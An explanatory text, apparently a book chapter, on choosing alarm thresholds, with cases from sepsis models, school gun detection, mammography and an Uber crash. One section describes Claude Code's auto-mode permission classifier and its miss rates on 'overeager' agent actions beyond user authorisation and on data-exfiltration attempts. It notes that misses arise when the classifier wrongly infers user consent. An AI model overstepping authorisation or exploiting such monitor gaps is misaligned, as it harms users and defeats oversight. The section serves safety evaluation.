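Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is far more common in hospitals than wanted people are on a street, but sepsis alarms still have low precision. This is because sepsis models have much higher false positive rates than face recognition systems.

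In 2018, Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

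With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, which gave it a detection rate of 33%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of sepsis cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. Its AUC was 0.63. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert could have led to earlier treatment in at most 7% of all sepsis cases.

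Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The company argued that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It also said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would miss even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds already missed, and the AUC would still be 0.63.

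The dispute over how to define sepsis is more serious, because changing which cases count can change all of these figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, imprecise and of little clinical use.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare them, they looked up the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

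| Health system | Threshold | Sepsis rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

A patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The number of alerts can also change while the threshold stays fixed, as when sepsis alerts rose during the pandemic. In the table, MetroHealth had a third of Oregon's false positive rate, but its precision was lower because its base rate of sepsis was much lower.

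The second version did better than the first at all four sites. At 60% detection, the first version's precision was between 7% and 14%. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

Two features of the study favor the new model. First, its developer advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. In Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the detection rate there from 60% to about 42%. Second, the model was already sending alerts to staff, and the study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could help a doubtful case meet the definition, and the alert would then count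 as correct.

Precision also depends on what counts as one case and what counts as a correct alert. The table counts each hospital visit once, and treats an alert as correct even if sepsis begins several days later. If every 15-minute score counts separately, and an alert is correct only if sepsis begins within four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts for each correct one.

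*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar drop elsewhere. With the second version's threshold at 25, precision was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

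### Alarm fatigue, and how a lower threshold can lose events

People who receive many alarms that need no action begin to respond more slowly or not at all, an effect known as alarm fatigue. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) measured this effect by filming nurses at work. In intensive care 87% of the alarms needed no action, as did 99% on an ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond when they had received more such alarms in the previous two hours.

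Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied reminders on clinicians' screens in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same patient's visit. But their responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, which suggests that the number and repetition of alerts mattered more than a gradual loss of attention. Both studies observed ordinary work and did not vary the alarms at random, so busier or more difficult cases may explain part of the effect.

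In a laboratory experiment described in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) controlled how often alarms were true. They report that about nine in ten participants responded at a rate close to the share of alarms that were real. For example, if half the alarms were real, these participants responded to about half.

This behaviour can cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. The number of real events that people act on is the number detected multiplied by the share of real alarms that get a response. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raises detections from 80 to 95, so people act on more real events only if the response rate falls by less than 16%.

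The table shows how many of the 100 real events people would act on under two assumptions. In one, they respond at random to a share of alarms equal to the precision, as in the experiment. In the other, they have time to check 100 alarms and choose them at random.

| Threshold | Alarms | Events detected | Acted on, response rate equal to precision | Acted on, time for 100 checks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
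| 0.8 | 59 | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 80 | 51 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 275 | 95 | 33 | 35 |

In both cases, the threshold of 0.2 detects the most events, but staff act on the fewest. Staff do better if they can see the scores. If they have time for 100 checks and start with the highest scores, they act on about 69 events whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.2. A hospital with a ranked list of patients can therefore use a lower threshold than one whose system sends identical alarms.

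Lowering an alarm's threshold to detect a few more patients can add many false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* tested several thresholds for a sepsis alarm in an emergency department over 15 months. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.036 raised detection from 76.4% to 80.1% and false alarms from 9.6 to 12.0 a day. At the higher threshold, there were about 16 false alarms for each patient detected. The published rates imply that the lower threshold would detect one more patient about every five weeks and add roughly 80 false alarms in that time. If staff responded slightly less often to the other alarms, they would miss more patients than the lower threshold added.

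### Automation bias

People can also trust a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should lead to a different decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Experience of radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
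|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A reviewer's agreement with an alarm is therefore weaker evidence than a judgement made without seeing the alarm, and human review may remove far fewer false alarms than its designers expect.

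Alarm fatigue tends to occur when most alarms are false, and automation bias when nearly all are correct. A nurse whose alarms are correct 4% of the time has good reason to doubt each one. A London police officer whose alerts are correct more than 99% of the time rarely sees a false one and gets little practice at rejecting it. Officers did let four of the ten wrongly flagged people pass, so they do not always defer to the system. But South East Londoner reports that in 2024 officers held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for 30 minutes after a false alert, even though he showed them several identity documents.

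### The alert at a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a packet of Doritos crisps. Software from Omnilert, which searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged the packet as a possible weapon.

Omnilert said that its reviewers judged that the image appeared to show a gun and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The district's team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal had also received the alert but did not realise it had been cancelled. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived, and the student said their guns were drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched him, found no weapon and showed him the image that had set off the alert.

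Omnilert acknowledged a false positive but said the process had worked as intended by quickly showing people the image. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the software had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. The county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time.

Each of these statements may be true of one step, but together the steps led to a boy being handcuffed over a packet of crisps. The model gave a harmless object a score high enough to trigger an alert, which any gun detector will sometimes do, since guns are very rare among the objects that school cameras record. The company's reviewers then wrongly confirmed the alert. Automation bias may have contributed, and the object may also have looked like a gun in the image. The district's reviewers correctly rejected the alert, but their decision had no effect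 because the alert had already reached someone who could call the police.

A higher threshold might have prevented this alert, but it could also have missed a real gun that was partly hidden. Waiting for the safety team to check the alert before sending it to the principal would have caused a short delay. Sending the cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and requiring them to check for it before calling the police, would not have lowered the detection rate.

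## Several thresholds in one system: cascades and human review

A system with one threshold has to act or do nothing, however doubtful the case. With two thresholds, it can act on scores at or above the upper one, ignore scores below the lower one, and send everything in between to a person or a slower check. The range between the two thresholds is the review band. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to decide, a choice researchers call the reject option.

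### The edges of the review band

Suppose a review costs r per case and the reviewer is always right. For a case with probability p, review is then the cheapest choice when r is below both the expected cost of acting, (1 − p) × C_FP, and that of doing nothing, p × C_FN, which means

r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP.

If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each review as a loss of r, this is Chow's rule, under which the machine decides only if the more likely class has a probability of at least 1 − r. Review is then never worthwhile when r is one half or more, because choosing the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

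When the two errors have unequal costs, the lower edge of the review band depends on the cost of a miss and the upper edge on the cost of a false positive. If a false positive costs 10 units, a miss 90 and a review 2, the band runs from 0.02 to 0.80. Without review, the system would have a single threshold of 0.10. As the cost of a review rises, the two edges move toward 0.10, and they meet there when a review costs 9 units.

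Real reviewers make mistakes, and automation bias makes them likely to repeat the system's. If a reviewer dismisses a share m of real events and wrongly acts on a share f of harmless cases, the expected cost of a review becomes

r + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP.

With m at 20% and f at 10%, the band in the example shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.26. At a probability of 0.5, acting straight away leads to an average loss of 5 units. A review leads to an average loss of 11.5 units, 9 of which come from real events that the reviewer dismisses.

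The invented system with 1,000 cases shows the same effect. Its scores are too high, so the edges apply to the observed share of real events in each band rather than to the scores. From the top band down, those shares are 85%, 45%, 10% and 0.7%. The table gives the total cost of three policies.

| Policy | Reviews | Cost with a perfect reviewer | Cost with the fallible reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
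| One threshold, at 0.5 or 0.2 | 0 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Review scores from 0.2 to 0.5 | 150 | 1,200 | 1,605 |
| Review scores from 0.2 to 0.8 | 216 | 972 | 1,953 |

If a perfect reviewer checked the wider band, 5 misses and 9 false alarms would remain, a result that no single threshold in this system can match. With the fallible reviewer, the operator gets better results by acting automatically on scores of 0.5 or higher. An operator therefore needs to measure reviewers' error rates before setting the upper threshold, for example by mixing cases with known answers into the review queue.

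### Spending a fixed number of reviews

The number of reviewers often limits how many cases people can review, and nobody sets a price per review. Muric and Minton (2026) study this problem in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assuming calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, reviewing a case with probability p of being positive prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. A fixed number of reviews therefore prevents the most errors when reviewers take the cases closest to 0.5.

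With unequal costs, a review saves the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP. This saving is largest at the single threshold the system would otherwise use, so in the example above the first reviews should go to cases near 0.10. A team that habitually sends cases near 0.5 to its reviewers would use many of its reviews where they save less.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases whose scores mostly lay near 0 or 1 and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. The best F1 was about 0.93 with a fifth of the cases under review, and each further review added less. They also applied the method to their own system for matching database records, where F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs under review. But they had no correct answers for these records, so they calculated F1 from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. An overconfident model would get a high F1 by this method, because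 few of its scores would be near the middle of the range.

Overconfidence also leaves few messages in the review band once the system is in use. The models that Tasawong and colleagues tested gave few ambiguous messages a middling score, so a review band in the middle of the score range would have caught few of the messages that most needed a second opinion.

### What a cascade does to the two error rates

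A review band sends only the doubtful cases to the slower check. A cascade sends it every case that the first stage flags, including those with the highest scores, and acts only if the last stage flags the case too. With two stages, the rates are

detection rate = D₁ × D₂

false positive rate = F₁ × F₂

where D₁ and F₁ are the first stage's rates on all cases, and D₂ and F₂ are the second stage's rates on the cases that the first stage flagged. None of these numbers can exceed 1. Adding a second stage without changing the first can therefore remove false positives but can only add misses, and it cannot recover a real event that the first stage let through.

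The gain depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose each stage, tested alone on all cases, detects 95% of real events and has a false positive rate of 10%.

| How the stages' errors overlap | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both err on exactly the same cases | 95% | 10% |
| Errors are independent | 90.25% | 1% |
| Same misses, independent false positives | 95% | 1% |
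| Both never err on the same case | 90% | 0% |

If the errors always coincide, the second stage achieves nothing. Partial overlap also does a lot of damage. If the two stages' flags on harmless cases have a correlation of ρ, the combined false positive rate, with F₁ and F₂ now both measured on all harmless cases, is

F₁ × F₂ + ρ × √[F₁(1 − F₁) × F₂(1 − F₂)].

If two stages each flag 10% of harmless cases, a correlation of 0.3 between their flags raises the share flagged by both from 1% to 3.7%. Correlation helps on real events, because the second stage then misses fewer of the events that the first one caught. Designers would like low correlation on harmless cases and high correlation on real events, but they can rarely choose the two separately.

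Designers usually set the first threshold in a cascade low, because a false positive at that stage leads only to another check. They accept many false positives so that nearly all real events reach the next stage.

### A permission classifier for a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks the user to approve these actions, and users accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier handles the approvals instead. Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a two-stage cascade.

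Both stages give the same model the same input: the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking, which has the same effect as a low threshold. If the answer is to block, the second stage asks the model to reason about the action before deciding. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in the user.

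Anthropic tested the cascade on 10,000 real tool calls (the agent's requests to run a command or use another program) from its employees' use of the agent. It also tested the cascade on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 generated attempts to send private data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
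|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false positives, but also about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had caught.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often calls are overeager, which Anthropic does not report. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, the second stage would prevent about 780 needless blocks for each extra overeager action it let through. A needless block usually leads to one retry, so the exchange looks good if the overeager action deletes a scratch file, but bad if it deletes a production database. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

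The 17% is also uncertain, since it corresponds to about 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% may be an average over repeated runs, because it doesn't match a whole number of actions (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%). The comparison between the two rows is more reliable than either figure, because both rows describe the same 52 actions and the second stage can only add misses.

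Anthropic found each of the 52 actions because an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A third stage that read the same messages could easily make the same mistake. Asking the user would add information that no stage has, if the user reads the question.

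### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read such questions. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it.

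The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

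If a block by either the classifier or the testers had been enough to stop a command, adding the testers would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch.

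The testers' performance is consistent with alarm fatigue. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to every developer. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many harmless ones either side would have blocked. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed and reported the study. But the gap is so large that correcting for these problems is more likely to change its size than its direction.

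Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a language model graded the harm.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans in August 2026. The study suggests that this change made users safer if they had been approving nearly every request. It offers little guidance for users who read every request, because they were not analyzed separately.

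### A first stage that costs almost nothing

Auto mode uses its cascade mainly to reduce false positives without reasoning about every action. A cascade can also make an expensive classifier affordable. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per case, and the first escalates a share e of cases, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an intermediate version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so a better second stage or a lower escalation rate could reduce the total only a little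 further.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the internal numbers a language model computes while writing a reply. Since the model already computes these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, so the system needed only roughly 5.5% of the computation required to run that classifier on all traffic. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' report of an eightfold reduction from the intermediate version.

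The second stage does not simply overrule the first. For an escalated exchange, the system computes

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is a logit, and compares the result with a final threshold. Suppose that threshold were 0, the probe gave 4 and the classifier gave −1. In an ordinary cascade, the classifier would clear the exchange. Here the combined value is 1.75, so the system blocks it. Combining the scores in this way limits the extra misses that a second stage would otherwise cause.

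A cascade works best if its two stages rely on different evidence. On a collection of harmful exchanges, two separate classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more of these exchanges than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test data itself, which inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

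In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 55,000 of every million queries went to the second stage, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% figure the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. If nearly all queries are harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05% under either definition. Like an ordinary deployment of live face recognition, the trial cannot provide a miss rate.

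When Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems in the same paper, the final version refused 0.050% of production traffic, about a third less than the older design's 0.073% but more than the intermediate cascade's 0.036%. Both publications also compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first generation of classifiers, which makes the improvement look larger. The final version's large advantage is in computation, since it uses 3.5% as much as the older design.

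### Execute, ask or refuse

Both of these cascades end in a yes or a no. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, a doubtful action may be harmful whatever the user wants, or fine if the user intended it. Asking the user is useful only in the second case. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse.

The model produces a probability for each choice. The system refuses if refusal is the most probable. Otherwise, it compares the other two:

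q = p_execute / (p_execute + p_ask).

The system executes the action if q reaches the threshold and asks if it does not. A higher score here means stronger evidence that the action may go ahead, so raising the threshold makes the system ask more often. Changing the threshold cannot turn a refusal into permission. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. Then q is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.67, and the system executes the action at a threshold of 0.5 but asks at 0.68.

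Chen and colleagues trained the model on 7,767 agent actions and tested it on another 1,436, from settings such as team chat, health records and password storage. Two language models labelled the actions, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. At a threshold of 0.68, the system asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. It refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused.

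They chose 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of the first two error rates on the test set, which makes the results slightly optimistic. A threshold of 0.65, chosen on separate data, gave similar results. Minimising that sum weights the two error rates equally, as Youden's index does. By this criterion, the best threshold was 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a ticketing system. An operator who considers an unauthorised change to a password far worse than an extra question would want a threshold above 0.78 for the password store.

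The system did worse on an email service that was not in its training data. It asked needlessly about 16.5% of actions and executed 7.7% of those it should have asked about. The percentages imply that the second figure is 3 of 39 actions, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 20%. The system still had the highest accuracy in that test, at 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. However, comparisons of the models' error rates deserve little weight, because the published rates imply different numbers of actions in each category even though all the models supposedly faced the same test.

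In Anthropic's study, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after they had handled many requests. People may therefore make better decisions when a system sends them fewer requests, so cutting needless ones could improve safety as well as convenience.

### One reader or two

In the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, a threshold determined how many radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, and one read each of the others, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

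*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The reduction measured in the trial was 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The table also includes recall counts from Healio's *Q&A* (2025) and counts of women and cancers from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.

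| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, with only 7 more false alarms. Precision rose from 26% to 30%.

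The researchers aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI support was not more than 20% higher than with double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that aim. The 12% reduction reported in headlines was not statistically significant, and the interval is also compatible with an 18% rise.

The threshold is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, because removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations gives people fewer chances to notice a cancer. The software also helped the radiologists find cancers by showing them its scores and, on examinations scoring 8 or more, its marks on suspicious areas. The trial tested the threshold and this help together, so it does not show that a hospital could adopt the threshold alone.

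It is also unclear how much the extra detections help patients. Screening found 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only 11, so most of the extra ones would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have become dangerous later, and others may never have. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more hopeful, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should help settle this. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* also notes that the trial used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists.

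Having one reader check low-scoring examinations provides a safeguard that a cascade lacks. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers applied an AI system to past examinations, with the threshold at a score of 10. Of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 7.3% (about 69) scored lower and would have been missed if nobody had read those examinations. Of 305 interval cancers, 40% had a score of 10, which suggests that examinations with a high score should be reviewed again after a normal reading.

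The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered MRI, which is more sensitive than mammography, to women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI risk score was high. Because the MRI follows a negative result, it can find cancers that the mammogram missed. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the MRI was less than a fifth of the rate in the comparison group.

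## Acting over time: persistence rules, delay and emergency braking

A car's braking system scores the road ahead many times a second, whereas a mammogram gets one score, which a radiologist can take minutes to consider. The system often has only a second or two to prevent a collision by braking. Its action module needs a rule for how long the evidence must last as well as a threshold for how strong it must be.

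### Why a score flickers

A pedestrian's score varies slightly from one camera frame to the next because the legs move, a headlight glints and the sensor adds noise. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, the score averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the threshold is 0.8. The score then reaches the threshold in about a quarter of frames. If the variation is independent from frame to frame, the score crosses the threshold, up or down, about 11 times a second, and brakes that responded to each crossing would pulse on and off.

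The simplest persistence rule acts only when the score reaches the threshold in several frames in a row. Suppose 1% of frames of an empty road produce a false positive. If these errors are independent, the chance that three given frames all produce one is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A car that runs for 400 hours a year at 30 frames a second scores about 43 million frames, so it would still brake needlessly about 43 times a year, which is too often.

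Errors in consecutive frames are also seldom independent. A shadow that resembles an obstacle in one frame looks almost the same in the next. In the table, the false positive rate stays at 1% per frame, and only the chance that a false positive continues into the next frame varies.

| Chance that a false positive continues | Chance of three in a row | False alarms per hour, one frame needed | False alarms per hour, three frames needed |
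|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,069 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 540 | 135 |
| 90% | 1 in 123 | 108 | 87 |

The three-frame rule removes nearly all false alarms if errors are independent from frame to frame, but only about a fifth if nine in ten false positives continue into the next frame. Multiplying single-frame error rates can therefore underestimate the false alarm rate by a factor of thousands, so an engineer should run the complete rule on recorded drives and count false alarms per hour. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor may help more than requiring another frame from the same camera, because a shadow that causes a false camera detection produces no radar echo.

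Requiring an unbroken run also causes missed detections. If the system has a 90% chance of detecting a real pedestrian in each frame, independent of the other frames, it detects the pedestrian in all of the first three only 73% of the time. A rule that requires detections in any three of the last five frames is met within five frames 99% of the time, with a false positive chance of about one in 100,000 under the same assumption.

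### Separate thresholds for on and off

Hysteresis, which household thermostats also use, sets a higher threshold for starting an action than for stopping it. Suppose a warning light receives the scores 0.78, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.77, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.58. With a single threshold of 0.8, the light comes on three times. If it comes on at 0.8 and goes off only below 0.6, it comes on once, at the second score, and stays on until the last score.

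With hysteresis, a score between the two thresholds, such as 0.7, leaves the system doing whatever it was already doing, whereas a score inside a review band sends the case to a person. Hysteresis stops an action from switching rapidly on and off, but it cannot prevent the action from starting by mistake, and it makes each mistaken action last longer. The extra time hardly matters for a warning light, but a needless brake application that continues until the score has fallen well below its starting level may bring the car to a halt in traffic.

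### Adding up the evidence

A rule that counts frames treats a score of 0.81 and a score of 0.99 as equal. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, gives stronger readings more weight. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive readings and stops when the product crosses one of two limits:

act when the product reaches (1 − β) / α

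dismiss the case when the product falls to β / (1 − α),

where α is roughly the accepted false positive rate and β the accepted miss rate. With α at 0.1% and β at 1%, the system acts when the product reaches 990 and dismisses the case when it falls to about 0.01. Two readings that are each 100 times as likely from a real event are enough to act. If each is only ten times as likely, the test needs three, and if each is three times as likely it needs seven. When the readings are independent, no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer readings on average.

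Wald's test assumes that the case is either real or harmless from the first reading. On a road, a pedestrian may step out after an hour of empty tarmac, and all that evidence of an empty road should not count against the new evidence. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and never letting the total fall below zero:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(likelihood ratio)).

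Suppose a detector flags 90% of frames with a pedestrian and 1% of frames without one. Each flagged frame adds ln(0.90 / 0.01), or about 4.5, to a running total, and each unflagged frame subtracts about 2.3. The system acts when the total reaches 11. If the detector flags two frames, misses the pedestrian in the third and flags her again in the fourth, the total is 4.5, 9.0, 6.7 and then 11.2, so the system acts on the fourth frame. A rule that needs three flags in a row would restart its count after the miss and act on the sixth frame at the earliest.

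Both methods depend on the frames being independent, as much as simple counting does. A frame that repeats the previous one has a likelihood ratio of 1, given the earlier frames, and should add nothing. If the system gives such frames full weight, its estimated probability that a shadow is an obstacle will rise toward 1 as long as the shadow stays in view.

### Delay in metres

At 39 mph, a car travels about 17 metres a second. Waiting for two more frames at 30 frames a second takes 0.07 seconds, in which the car travels 1.2 metres. That small delay is a reasonable trade-off for fewer false alarms, but the car would travel the full 17 metres if the system waited a second.

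A car travelling at 39 mph stops in about 22 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but within the ability of an ordinary car on a dry road. If it starts braking 22 metres from a pedestrian, it stops just in time, but if it starts a second later, it has less than 5 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 35 mph. This calculation leaves out the further time needed to process the images and build up pressure in the brakes.

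### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, first by radar and then by lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

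| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
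| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its repeated reclassifications also made its predictions of her movement worse. It normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but whenever it changed the classification, it stopped using those positions and treated the object as new. It could predict that a new "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

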